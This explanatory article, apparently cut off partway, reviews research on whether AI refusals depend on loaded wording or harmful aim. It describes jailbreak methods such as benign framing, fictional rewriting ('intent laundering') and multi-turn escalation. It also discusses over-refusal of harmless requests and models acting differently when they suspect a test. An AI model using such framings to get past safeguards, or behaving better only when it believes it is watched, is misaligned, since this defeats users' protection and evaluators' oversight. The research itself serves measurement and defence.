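# Does obvious harm in a prompt change whether an AI model treats the conversation as adversarial?

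## What it means for a model to treat a conversation as adversarial

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train the chat models behind ChatGPT and Claude to refuse certain requests, such as help with a theft or with building a weapon. The model receives only text and cannot check who is writing or what that person will do with the answer, so its response depends on the message and the earlier conversation. Some people get around refusals by making a harmful request look innocent, and researchers have tried to measure how much a model's caution depends on the harm being obvious.

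OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which announced the company's rules for how its models should behave, gives the example of two people asking about shoplifting. One wants tips on getting away with it. The other runs a small store and asks which methods to look out for. OpenAI wanted the model to refuse the thief and give the shopkeeper a list. It conceded that a thief could use the shopkeeper's list, but treated that as human misuse to be handled under its usage policies.

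A thief who claims to own a shop still has the same harmful aim (what he would use the answer for), but his claim lowers the salience of the request (how plainly it shows that its purpose is harmful). Benign framing means presenting a request with a harmful aim as ordinary, professional or fictional. If the framing gets the model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse, the thief has carried out a jailbreak.

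It would be a mistake to count every difference between the two answers as a fault, because developers ask for some of it. Under the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) wants a refusal whenever a user indicates illicit intent, even where the model would give the same information in another context, on the ground that helping would implicitly endorse the plan. One of its examples is a user who is building a spherical bomb and wants its volume so as to buy enough explosives. The model should refuse him, although the formula is in any school textbook. Someone who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb and says nothing about building one should get the number. For detailed instructions on making dangerous drugs or weapons, on the other hand, OpenAI allows no exception for context, so an innocent framing should gain the user nothing. A tester who finds a gap between blunt and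 innocent versions of a request therefore has to ask first which kind of information was at stake. (The Model Spec is still in force: OpenAI described it as its formal framework for model behavior in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).)

A model can refuse one message without treating the whole conversation as adversarial. In its guidance for Claude, Anthropic says that when people clearly show malicious intentions, Claude may want to be more cautious about related tasks it would otherwise help with. That caution continues after the message that prompted it, but a model could also refuse a blunt request and then answer the next question as if it had never refused. To distinguish the two, a tester has to send an ordinary message after the refusal and compare the reply with the reply to the same message in a new conversation.

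### How refusal training works

A language model starts out as a predictor of text, and nothing at that stage reliably makes it refuse. Developers then continue the training on example exchanges. Some pair a harmful request with a refusal and others pair a harmless request with a helpful answer, and the training adjusts the model's internal numbers until the desired replies become more probable. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that this training minimizes as a weighted sum, which in simplified form is

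L = α × (error on refusing harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (error on answering harmless ones)

where α lies between 0 and 1. A larger α should make the model harder to jailbreak and may make it less dependable on ordinary tasks. Developers often add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own replies and a scoring system rewards the good ones.

Neither term in the sum contains a reason for refusing. Suppose that every harmful request in the examples includes loaded wording (words that sound openly criminal or violent) and that no harmless request does. A model that refuses because of the wording would then make the same errors on the training data as one that refuses because of the request's aim, so the data would give no basis for preferring either model. Real training sets are less extreme, so a model may well learn some of both. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026)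 describes a prompt as carrying two signals, semantic intent and surface wording, as a way of reasoning about training. It does not claim that the network stores the two separately. Training can even tie refusal to neutral phrases that happen to recur in harmful examples.

The difference shows only when a request's wording suggests a different aim from its real one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a running program. The reverse case is a harmful request made without loaded words. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) sorts public test prompts into four groups, by whether the aim is harmful and whether the prompt contains loaded words.

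Safety training no longer relies only on refusal pairs. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) describe the older practice as teaching a model either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's intent. They consider it strong against openly malicious prompts but brittle when the user hides their intent. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to a method that scores the safety of the answer instead. A model trained this way may give general information and leave out the dangerous detail. A test that has categories only for refusals and harmful answers will misclassify that reply.

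### Three meanings of "safety awareness"

Researchers sometimes say that a model is "aware" that a request is dangerous. This can refer to any of three observations, which require different methods to measure.

The most common is behavior: the model refuses. Anyone with access to the model can observe this, and it is what most tests count.

Another sign is a remark that the request looks dangerous, which may appear in the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. Yuan and colleagues print an example from o3, an OpenAI model that preceded GPT-5, in which the reasoning classes a request as help with an explosive device and concludes that policy requires a refusal. A model may also write that it is probably being tested. This is stated test suspicion, which some papers call verbalized evaluation awareness. It should have its own column in the results because it concerns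 the experimenter's purpose rather than the user's, though both kinds of remark can come just before a refusal.

The remaining sense concerns the model's internal state. As a model processes a message, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A researcher can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these activations whether the message is harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that a model's internal representation of harmfulness is distinct from its decision to refuse.

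Any one of the three can occur alone. A model that has learned to refuse at certain words may refuse a request that it internally registers as harmless, and may do so in a stock sentence that mentions no suspicion. A model can also register harm without refusing, because the step from registering harm to refusing is learned, and an attack can interfere with that step alone. Sometimes the model should not refuse, as when a user asks how a historical massacre unfolded, even though the question concerns grave harm. In its written reasoning, which is also generated text, a model can state a suspicion and still help, or state one only because similar passages were common in training, with no corresponding internal state. A tester can learn little from the absence of a stated suspicion, particularly when the developer hides the reasoning or the model writes none.

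A refusal in a commercial product may not come from the chat model. Many services run a guard model, a separate model that screens messages or answers for harm. When the guard model blocks a request, the user sees a refusal.

### Counting harmful answers and needless refusals

The standard measure of how easily a model gives in to attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that the study's judge scores as ending in a harmful answer. In any paper, both how attempts are counted and how the judge scores answers need checking.

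Studies differ in what they count as an attempt. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published success rates are generally calculated per goal. If a tester tries the same goal 50 times and one answer is harmful, many studies record one success out of one. Others take a single answer per goal. Both figures have the same name, although they measure different things.

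The judge can be a person, a list of phrases or another model. Keyword matching counts an answer as a success if it contains none of a list of stock refusals, so a reply of pure nonsense passes. A judge model is a language model that scores whether an answer is harmful, usually against written criteria. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), for instance, a guard model serves as the judge and applies a rubric of meaningful compliance with the harmful aim, and three people check a subset of its labels and settle disagreements by majority vote. Human checks of this kind matter because a judge's mistakes need not cancel out. If α now stands for the true share of harmful answers, the expected score is

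(share of harmful answers the judge catches) × α + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which two systems each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge correctly labels 80% of each system's answers. Because the mix of errors differs between the two, one system scores 60% on average and the other 46%, and a reader would wrongly conclude that one was safer.

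Over-refusal is the opposite failure, in which the model refuses a harmless request, often because it sounds harmful. Anthropic's guidance lists misjudging a request by its superficial features as a fault Claude should avoid. The over-refusal rate is measured on harmless requests and the attack success rate on harmful ones, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other. The invented results below cover 100 requests, half of them with a harmful aim, and assume that any answer to a harmful request is harmful.

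| Invented requests | Number | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful aim, loaded wording | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Harmful aim, plain wording | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Harmless aim, loaded wording | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Harmless aim, plain wording | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The attack success rate is 4 out of 50, or 8%, and the over-refusal rate is 16 out of 50, or 32%. Both seem to result from how the model reacts to loaded wording, since it refused 61 of the 65 requests with such wording and only 1 of the 35 without it. The attack success rate is low mainly because the test contained so few harmful requests in plain language. If the 50 harmful requests had been split evenly between loaded and plain wording, and the model had behaved the same way, it would have answered 20 of them, for an attack success rate of 40%.

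### Attacks that take several messages

A multi-turn attack is a jailbreak spread over several messages, each of which can respond to the model's last reply. In one form, gradual escalation, each message goes only slightly further than the one before. The US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) calls this technique Crescendo and describes the attacker as taking small, seemingly benign steps while avoiding the direct request that could trigger a safeguard.

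A scope change is a message that departs sharply in subject or severity from the conversation so far. It need not be an attack, since switching from recipes to tax law also counts. It also differs from salience, which is how obvious the harm is. A harmful question can come abruptly in bland language, or it can be openly harmful but follow a gradual build-up. If a model refuses a message that is both abrupt and blunt, either the scope change or the salience could be the cause.

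Scoring is less settled for conversations than for single messages. *ADVERSA* (2026) uses both the share of conversations that end in a jailbreak and the round in which the jailbreak first occurs. The round matters because a jailbreak on the first message is no evidence that a gradual approach works, even if the attacker could have sent more messages.

### The four things a test must keep apart

The obvious experiment is to compare how often an attacker succeeds with a blunt, one-message request and with a patient conversation. But this tends to change several things at once. In the conversation, the attacker uses milder words, builds up a history with the model, and gets several chances. He may also end up with something less dangerous than what he would have asked for bluntly. If the conversation succeeds more often, any of these differences could explain it.

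To isolate the effect of wording, the tester keeps the aim of the request fixed and changes only the language. This is difficult because softer requests are often vaguer and get vaguer answers. Someone who didn't write the two versions should confirm that a full answer to either would give the same practical help.

To isolate the effect of purpose, the tester changes the purpose and keeps the wording as similar as possible. OpenAI's two questions about the volume of a bomb come close to this, since both contain the word "bomb" but only one mentions a plan to build one.

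Testing the effect of conversation history requires sending the same final message both alone and at the end of an escalating exchange. A third condition, with a harmless exchange of the same length before the final message, is worth adding because an effect of length could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of escalation.

The number of attempts works differently from the rest. Let p be the chance that a single try produces a harmful answer. Wording, aim and history can each change p. Additional tries can leave p exactly where it was and still raise the reported rate, because the chance of at least one success in K independent tries is

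1 − (1 − p)^K

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if each try has a 1% chance of success, 90 tries have about a 60% chance of at least one success, though no single try has become more effective. This calculation assumes that the tries are independent and that the chance of success per try stays fixed. An attacker who reads each refusal and adjusts the next message breaks both assumptions, so a ten-message conversation cannot simply count as ten tries. Counting it as one try would make the attack look more effective than it is.

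## Separating loaded words from harmful aims in a single request

A request's aim can be harmful or harmless, and its wording can be loaded or plain. If a test set includes only harmful requests with loaded wording and harmless requests with plain wording, it can't show whether a model is reacting to the words or to the aim. Testing that difference requires harmful requests in plain wording or harmless requests in loaded wording.

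### Kwon's four groups of prompts

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, the independent researcher Alex Kwon filled each of the four cells with 120 prompts from public datasets. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 requests. Before looking at any results, Kwon fixed a list of trigger words in eight categories, such as violence, drugs and fraud, and counted an AdvBench prompt as loaded if it contained at least one of them. The harmless prompts with loaded wording came from the safe prompts in *XSTest* that Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote to sound dangerous. The plain harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

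The main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Aim | Wording | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Loaded | 100% |
| Harmful | Plain | 100% |
| Harmless | Loaded | 59% |
| Harmless | Plain | 8% |

Kwon summarized the four cells with a logistic regression. This is a model of the odds of refusal, meaning the chance that the model refuses divided by the chance that it answers:

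ln(odds of refusal) = b + 5.12 × (1 if the aim is harmful) + 2.20 × (1 if the wording is loaded)

Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives a multiplier for the odds of refusal, which is about 167 for a harmful aim and about 9 for loaded wording. Suppose a model refuses 1% of plain harmless requests (an invented baseline), or odds of 1 to 99. Loaded wording alone would raise the odds to 9 to 99, a refusal rate of about 8%. A harmful aim alone would raise them to 167 to 99, a rate of about 63%. With both, the rate would be about 94%. The same factor of 9 adds 7 percentage points to the refusal rate for harmless requests and 31 to the rate for harmful ones, so a tester who reports the effect of wording in percentage points should also report the starting rate.

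Neither multiplier's exact value is very reliable. Qwen refused all 240 harmful prompts, so a larger coefficient for harm would always fit the data at least as well. The published 5.12 probably reflects a penalty on large coefficients, which standard software applies by default. The multiplier for wording looks too small for the same reason, since refusal rates of 59% and 8% imply an odds ratio of about 16.

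That ratio of 16 is also hard to attribute to vocabulary alone, because the two harmless groups come from different datasets and differ in style too. Kwon therefore treats the wording effect as an upper bound. The groups also follow different definitions of "loaded". Only 54 of the harmless prompts met the strict word-list test, and Kwon used XSTest's safe prompts whether or not they contained a listed word.

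Kwon bases the main conclusion on the two harmful groups, which share a source. The model refused both groups at the same rate, with or without loaded words, and a probe of its activations scored them almost identically for harm. But a model that already refuses everything cannot refuse more, so this comparison could hardly have found an effect of wording. Kwon repeated the experiment on SmolLM2-1.7B, another small open model that refuses less. It refused 66% of the loaded harmful prompts, 59% of the plain harmful ones and 12% of the loaded harmless ones. The coefficients fell to 2.83 for harm and 0.55 for wording, which multiply the odds of refusal by about 17 and 1.7.

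The gap between 59% and 12% is far too large to be due to chance, but the 7-point gap between the two harmful groups could be. If the second run also had 120 prompts per cell, the standard error of that smaller gap is about 6 points. For these two models, the aim clearly matters more than the listed words, and the words may have had no effect on harmful requests.

### Changing a single word

Prompts from different groups differ in many ways at once. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, avoided this problem by changing one word at a time in prompts to eight open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. To avoid the ceiling in Kwon's first experiment, they kept only the 321 of 1,353 harmful prompts that their main model, Qwen3.5-4B, refused no more than 80% of the time. They then inserted one unrelated harm word from a list of 99. On a shared set of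 130 of these prompts, adding a word at the end raised refusal by 10 to 49 points, depending on the model.

An inserted word can apparently change the request as the model interprets it, not just the vocabulary, even when the person who wrote the prompt still wants the same thing. When asked in a fresh chat which word did not belong, Qwen3.5-4B could often identify it, but the model did not ignore such a word when answering. In a related experiment, Zhang and colleagues added the ten words with the strongest effect to harmless prompts. In 98.6% of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of what the user wanted.

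Swapping a word for a synonym is a cleaner test. Zhang and colleagues took harmless requests that a model refused and replaced one content word with a synonym not associated with harm. Refusal fell by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model. Replacing a word they expected to have no effect changed refusal by at most 2 points, so chance variation between runs does not explain the drop. They chose the words for the main test partly by measuring the model's internal states, so these words were unusually influential. Swapping an ordinary word would presumably reduce refusal less.

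Word choice alone can affect whether a model refuses, at least for harmless but borderline requests. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a benchmark's refusal rate depends partly on the words in its prompts, and that evaluators should control for this.

### Rewriting whole test sets

Kwon selected prompts without certain words, and Zhang and colleagues edited single words. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026), of the data-labeling company Labelbox, rewrote entire requests and found a far larger effect on far more capable models. They began by examining the test sets themselves.

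The researchers first checked for duplicates using a standard measure of sentence similarity. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's requests have a near-identical partner. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% are unique, against nearly 94% in a sample of the same size from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. HarmBench, another common set of harmful requests, has fewer duplicates. At 0.85, 16% of its requests have one, against 3.5% in the matching math sample. Duplicates matter because a model that handles one request well gets credit for it many times.

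Their audit of loaded phrases is less exact. They listed the 40 most frequent words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench combined, and found many that refer openly to a crime or an intention to evade detection, such as "without getting caught", in which each word is harmless by itself. They present the lists as word clouds, which show that such phrases are frequent but not what share of the requests contain one. They also argue that real attackers rarely write like this, which may well be right, but an audit of datasets cannot establish it.

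For the main experiment, Golchin and Wetter used 207 requests from AdvBench, after removing near-duplicates, and all 200 from HarmBench. They added 288 from StrongREJECT, which they had not used when designing the rewriting method. This count excludes 25 requests that also appear in AdvBench. GPT-5.1 then rewrote each request to remove loaded wording while preserving its aim. The researchers sent the original and rewritten requests to ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Claude Sonnet 4 replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the StrongREJECT requests.

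| Test set | Requests | Mean attack success, original | Mean attack success, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

These figures use one rewritten version of each request, so extra attempts cannot account for the rise. The high averages are also not due to one weak model, since every model had an attack success rate of at least 70% on each of the three sets of rewritten requests. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to none of the original AdvBench requests and to 81% of the rewritten ones. Nine of the ten models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones might do better.

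Golchin and Wetter infer that loaded wording largely drives refusals, and that safety test sets measure models' reaction to this wording more than their reaction to malicious intent. The first half of their evidence, the very low rate on the original requests, fits this inference but would fit equally well if the models were recognizing the harmful aim. The inference therefore depends on exactly what the rewriting changed.

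### What the rewriting changed

GPT-5.1 replaced loaded words in the requests with neutral ones and also moved real people and institutions into an invented setting, such as a game world. Every rewritten request in the results went through both steps, and Golchin and Wetter report no version with only one of them. A fictional setting is itself a form of benign framing, so a model could pay close attention to aims and still give harmful help because it took the aim to be designing a game. This failure would be just as serious in practice as relying too heavily on wording, but it would need a different fix.

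Golchin and Wetter also describe the rewritten requests as implying the harmful intent instead of stating it. The two columns of results therefore come from requests that differ in wording, setting and how explicit the aim is. To separate these effects, an experimenter would need at least one version that states the same aim in neutral words in a real-world setting, and another that keeps the loaded words in the fictional setting.

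Rewriting may also have changed the aim of some requests, and a helpful answer to a request that had become harmless would not be a safety failure. GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the answers, in separate calls. When judging an answer to a rewritten request, it received the original malicious aim and counted the answer as a success only if it served that aim and its details would work in the real world. For the original requests, it used different instructions and scored only safety. The two columns were therefore measured slightly differently, though the practicality requirement on its own made it harder for answers to rewritten requests to count as successes.

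Golchin and Wetter checked the judge against three human experts on 100 answers. It agreed with the experts' majority on 90% of the safety labels and 94% of the practicality labels. Pairs of experts agreed with each other on only 82% and 77%, respectively. A majority of three is steadier than any one person and therefore easier to agree with, so these figures don't show that the judge is better than the experts.

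High agreement is also easy to achieve when most answers belong in one category. If 85 of the 100 answers were unsafe, for example, a judge that called everything unsafe would agree with the experts 85% of the time. Golchin and Wetter cite this imbalance as their reason for not reporting a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. But the rise is too large for the judge's errors to be the main explanation. Even if the judge had wrongly labeled as harmful a tenth of all answers to the rewritten AdvBench requests, the increase would exceed 70 points.

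The models' settings also limit the result. Golchin and Wetter set reasoning to low for Gemini 3 Pro and, for the other models that offered a choice, turned it off or used a non-reasoning version. They say the task does not require advanced reasoning. That may be true of answering the request, but reasoning could help a model infer that a story about a game has a real-world purpose. It might also make a harmful answer more thorough. Without a run at normal settings, it is unclear which effect would be larger.

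In the experiment, these models, with little or no reasoning, gave harmful help with most of the aims in these sets once someone had disguised the aims in this particular way. It is unknown how much of the effect came from vocabulary.

### Why plain wording helped in one study and not the other

Kwon found that models refused harmful AdvBench requests without loaded words just as often as those with them. But when Golchin and Wetter removed loaded words from AdvBench requests, refusals mostly disappeared. The two studies also had a model family in common. Golchin and Wetter tested a larger Qwen2.5 model than Kwon did, and removing loaded words raised the attack success rate against it on AdvBench from 4% to 92%.

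The studies probably disagree because they define plain wording differently. Kwon's word list does not catch "commit insider trading", so a request with that phrase went into the plain group, but Golchin and Wetter give the same phrase as an example of loaded wording. Kwon's plain requests can still name the crime, whereas Golchin and Wetter's rewritten requests leave the model to infer it. If this explains the disagreement, how explicitly a request states its aim may matter more than its vocabulary, and a test that only deletes alarming words could badly understate a model's weakness.

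*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) offers a way to record the difference. Two judge models rate each rewritten request on whether it still asks for the same thing at the same level of detail, and separately on how explicit its wording is, from 1 to 10. A 5 or 6 means that the request names the harmful action in neutral language. A 3 or 4 means that a reader has to infer the harm from euphemism or indirection. By these definitions, the insider-trading request would probably get a 5 or 6, and most of Golchin and Wetter's rewritten requests would get a 4 or less. The top of the scale is less useful here because a 9 or 10 can reflect graphic vocabulary, an openly stated malicious purpose, or both. A tester who wants to distinguish between the two should give each its own score.

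Two smaller experiments had similar results. In one, Kwon wrote 24 ambiguous requests, such as one about getting into a locked phone, and gave each to Qwen2.5-1.5B with an innocent purpose, with a malicious purpose and with none. The model refused 8 requests when the stated purpose was innocent, 15 when there was none and 17 when it was malicious. The underlying request was the same each time, so the stated purpose must have made the difference. Stating an innocent purpose had the larger effect, but a dishonest user would also state one. The experiment tested only one small model on 24 requests, so the evidence is weak.

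The other comes from Zhang and colleagues. In 57 harmless prompts, a whole phrase seemed to provoke refusal, and "without getting caught" was again among the examples. Deleting the phrase lowered refusal by 4 to 50 points, although the change for the Llama model could have been chance. Such a phrase contains no alarming word but indicates a good deal about the request's purpose. As Zhang and colleagues point out, deleting it also changes the request, so the drop does not measure the effect of wording alone.

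The claim that explicitness matters more than vocabulary remains an inference. Kwon's four-way comparison used models with under 2 billion parameters, while Golchin and Wetter mostly tested much larger commercial models, which may respond to words and aims differently than small ones do. Neither study included a request that implies its aim in plain words without a fictional setting. Comparing such a request with one that states its aim plainly, on the same models, would show whether the implicitness or the fiction explains the results.

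### Refusing harmless requests because of how they sound

If models refuse requests because of their wording, they should also refuse some harmless requests with similar wording. Röttger and colleagues documented such refusals in 2023 using 250 safe prompts of ten types, including figures of speech, definitions of alarming terms and questions about violence in video games. They also made 200 unsafe counterparts by changing safe prompts as little as possible. People classified every answer.

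Llama 2, Meta's open model of that year, did worst. With its original system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message), it fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in safe contexts such as games and sports, often after acknowledging the context. Without the system prompt, full refusals fell to 14%, so much of the problem came from the instructions rather than the trained model. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and partly refused 2%. A model from the French company Mistral refused almost nothing, but it also complied with very unsafe prompts, which is why the test needs the unsafe counterparts. Röttger and colleagues blamed "lexical overfitting", meaning the models were too sensitive to certain words. Those models are long out of date, though Kwon's 59% came from the same prompts on a newer one.

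Two studies from 2026 trained models to find out where sensitivity to loaded words comes from. In one, Kim and Kim picked five words that often occur in harmful requests (drug, kill, money, steal and shoot) and trained five versions of a model on the same 256 harmful requests. Each version was assigned a different word, and only the answers to the roughly 51 requests containing that word included an explicit refusal. The other answers just explained what was wrong with the request. They then tested the versions on 250 harmless requests, 50 for each word. Each version became less willing to help when its own word appeared, while its behavior on the other words stayed largely the same. Since every training request was harmful, a difference in aims cannot explain this result, and pairing a word with refusals was enough to produce it.

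Xue and colleagues used GPT-4o to remove the harm from each harmful training request and keep everything else, so that a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. They call what is left a refusal trigger, and kept only the triggers that GPT-4o would answer. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.63% of these triggers. After safety training on the original harmful requests, it refused 100%, or 71.37% if the training also included ordinary harmless examples.

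The 100% refusal rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because that model saw only refusals in training and may have learned to refuse everything. The model that also trained on harmless examples provides better evidence. Xue and colleagues paraphrased the leftovers in three steps, each further from the original, and that model's refusal rate fell from 71.37% to 45.38% by the last step. Refusals became less frequent with distance from the training requests, but they were still common for sentences that had lost much of their content.

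Their remedy is to put the leftovers back into the training data, this time with helpful answers. They compared 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 generic ones from Alpaca. Some of the results for the Llama 3 version were:

| | Before safety training | With generic examples | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, everyday requests (Koala) | 5% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
| Refused, math problems (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
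| Refused, harmless but harmful-sounding requests (OR-Bench, hard set) | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| Attack success, harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |

The matched examples clearly did better on harmless requests, with roughly a ninetieth of the data. Xue and colleagues also claim that their method brings refusals below the level before safety training, but most of their figures contradict this, including all the refusal rates above. Close matching also matters. When the researchers trained on looser paraphrases of the leftovers, refusals on everyday requests rose back to between 55% and 60%.

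Safety declined, however. Attack success on SORRY-Bench rose from 1.36% with generic examples to 7.95% with matched ones, and from 8.22% to 25.33% in a variant that used reinforcement learning. Keyword matching determined what counted as a success, so some of these successes may be useless answers. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm false alarms do in a particular product.

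## Checking whether the refusal comes from suspicion of a test

The requests in standard test sets have odd vocabulary, and the best-known ones have also circulated online for years, so they may have been in a model's training data. A model might refuse one because it looks like a safety test, not because it looks harmful. In that case, a high refusal rate on the benchmark would be poor evidence of how the model treats a real user with the same aim. Softer wording could also reduce refusals just by making a request look less like a test. Golchin and Wetter's rewriting experiment can't rule this out, because they ran their models with little or no reasoning, so the models wrote hardly any text that could have shown suspicion.

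*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's documentation in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment. The model had stated its suspicion of a test so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

### Suspecting a test and suspecting an attacker

A model can write that a user is trying to trick it without writing that anyone is testing it. A remark about a trick is evidence that the model treats the user as an adversary, while a remark about a test supports the rival explanation. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, wrote grading rules to separate the two. The rules count it as test suspicion if the model writes in its reasoning that the request may be a test of its honesty, but not if it writes that a user has invented a film scene to get around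 safety guidelines. GPT-5-mini, applying these rules, agreed with a human grader on 36 of 40 answers about whether the model genuinely suspected a test.

The rules still leave some overlap between suspicion of a test and suspicion of an attacker. "The user is testing my boundaries" counts as test suspicion, although an attacker tests a model's boundaries too. Zhuang and Aranguri put such remarks in a safety category, which covers cases where the model thinks the user is checking what it will or won't do. One of their examples is a remark that the user is testing whether the system can be tricked. Some of these remarks may express suspicion of an attacker.

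A model may also decide that a scenario isn't real. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) labels this separately because it can be a reason to help. In one of the paper's examples, the model reasons that a request is safe because the blog it mentions is fake. Giving every mention of a test or simulation the same label would mix reasons for refusing with reasons for complying.

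### How often stated suspicion accompanies refusal

In *Evaluation Faking*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 17 open models with harmful requests from StrongREJECT, each wrapped in a well-known role-play jailbreak. They varied how much the model knew about the evaluation. A second model checked the written reasoning for signs that the tested model recognized a test, and its labels matched human labels on 95% of 400 samples. Results for five of the larger models appear below, with the share of safe answers first and the share that recognized a test second.

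| Model | Plain prompt | Told about the test | Given records of earlier test items | Given the records, told there was no test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55% / 3% | 100% / 94% | 93% / 55% | 74% / 11% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72% / 9% | 100% / 59% | 99% / 38% | 96% / 5% |
| Mistral Large | 3% / 0% | 78% / 74% | 92% / 97% | 72% / 6% |
| QwQ-32B | 9% / 12% | 40% / 43% | 58% / 60% | 20% / 21% |
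| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% / 6% | 34% / 80% | 7% / 92% | 2% / 7% |

All five models gave more safe answers when the researchers told them about the test. But that message also named the evaluation's topic and possible consequences, so the result doesn't show that a model would recognize a test from a harmful request alone. With the plain prompt, which is closer to an ordinary benchmark run, none of the 17 models recognized a test in more than 12% of its answers. DeepSeek-V3 answered safely 55% of the time and recognized a test 3% of the time, so at least 52% of its answers were safe and stated no suspicion of a test.

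The records of earlier test items seem to have made Mistral Large's answers safer even when it rarely recognized the test. When Fan and colleagues added a false assurance that there was no test, its recognition rate fell from 97% to 6%, but it still gave safe answers 72% of the time. With similar instructions and no records or assurance, it had given safe answers 6% of the time. The model may have reacted to a run of harmful requests, copied its own earlier refusals, or suspected a test without saying so. Fan and colleagues report that a basic memory makes a model 2.3 times as likely to recognize the test and raises its safety score by 19%, but the increased recognition may not be the cause of the higher score. DeepSeek-R1 is a clear exception to the general pattern of safety rising with recognition, since it recognized the test in 92% of cases with the records and still gave mostly unsafe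 answers.

Zhuang and Aranguri studied suspicion that arises without any such hints. They used 55 prompts from FORTRESS, a benchmark of harmful, jailbreak-style requests about national security and public safety, choosing the ones that provoked the most suspicion of a test. They sampled 500 answers to each prompt from Qwen3-32B.

| Stated test suspicion in the answer | Share of answers | Refused |
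|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| A test of ability, such as following instructions | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| A test of safety, such as willingness to refuse | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test of an unspecified kind | 4.0% | 77.2% |

The overall refusal rate was 44.7%. Even if stated suspicion caused all the extra refusals, it would account for only 10 points of that rate, and these prompts were selected because they provoke suspicion. Some of the difference in refusal rates also comes from the prompts. When each prompt counts equally, the gap between answers where the model says it suspects a safety test and answers with no stated suspicion shrinks from 45 points to 35.

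Zhuang and Aranguri compared Qwen's answers to the same prompts and found that it complied 57% of the time when it suspected a test of ability and 25% of the time when it suspected a test of safety. This makes sense if the model treats compliance as the way to pass an ability test. Many FORTRESS prompts include elaborate formatting demands, which can make them look like ability tests.

### Inserting and deleting the suspicion

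A correlation could also arise because a model already heading toward a refusal mentions a test along the way. To check, Zhuang and Aranguri took reasoning that contained no test suspicion, cut it off at a random point, added one sentence, and let Qwen continue 50 times for each of 52 prompts. Qwen refused 58.7% of the time when the sentence said the user might be testing the model, 48.8% when it mentioned a test of following complex instructions, and 70.7% when it mentioned a test of the ability to refuse.

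That 22-point difference is causal, but a sentence about the ability to refuse is also a hint to refuse, as Zhuang and Aranguri acknowledge. The closest match in wording was between sentences about testing the model "for capabilities" and "for safety", and there the difference was only 6 points. (One passage in the paper swaps refusal and compliance when describing these results. The detailed table has them the right way round.)

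The experiment is less informative about whether suspicion itself raises refusal. Of the 52 original answers, 42.3% were refusals, a lower rate than after any of the inserted sentences, but with so few answers the standard error is about 7 points. Every inserted sentence also began with "Wait", which might make a model reconsider whatever comes next. A neutral sentence with the same opening would have tested this, but Zhuang and Aranguri don't report using one.

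In *Verbalized eval awareness inflates measured safety*, Aranguri and Bloom (2026) deleted sentences in which Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, said it suspected a test. Zhuang and Aranguri report that in Kimi, the sentence itself was found to drive the change in compliance. But when they deleted such sentences from Qwen3-32B's reasoning, the model restated the same kind of suspicion in about two thirds of the continuations, usually in the next sentence. In Qwen, the prompt and the earlier reasoning seem to produce the remark, so deleting it leaves its cause in place.

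### Changing the model's internals

Researchers can also change the activations that accompany a suspicion of being tested. Abdelnabi and Salem did this in three open reasoning models: QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B and a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests that differed only in whether a website or organization looked real or obviously fictitious. A judge model marked the passages of the models' reasoning that mentioned a test. The researchers then trained a probe to detect these passages from the activations, and edited the models' weights to strengthen or weaken the pattern the probe found.

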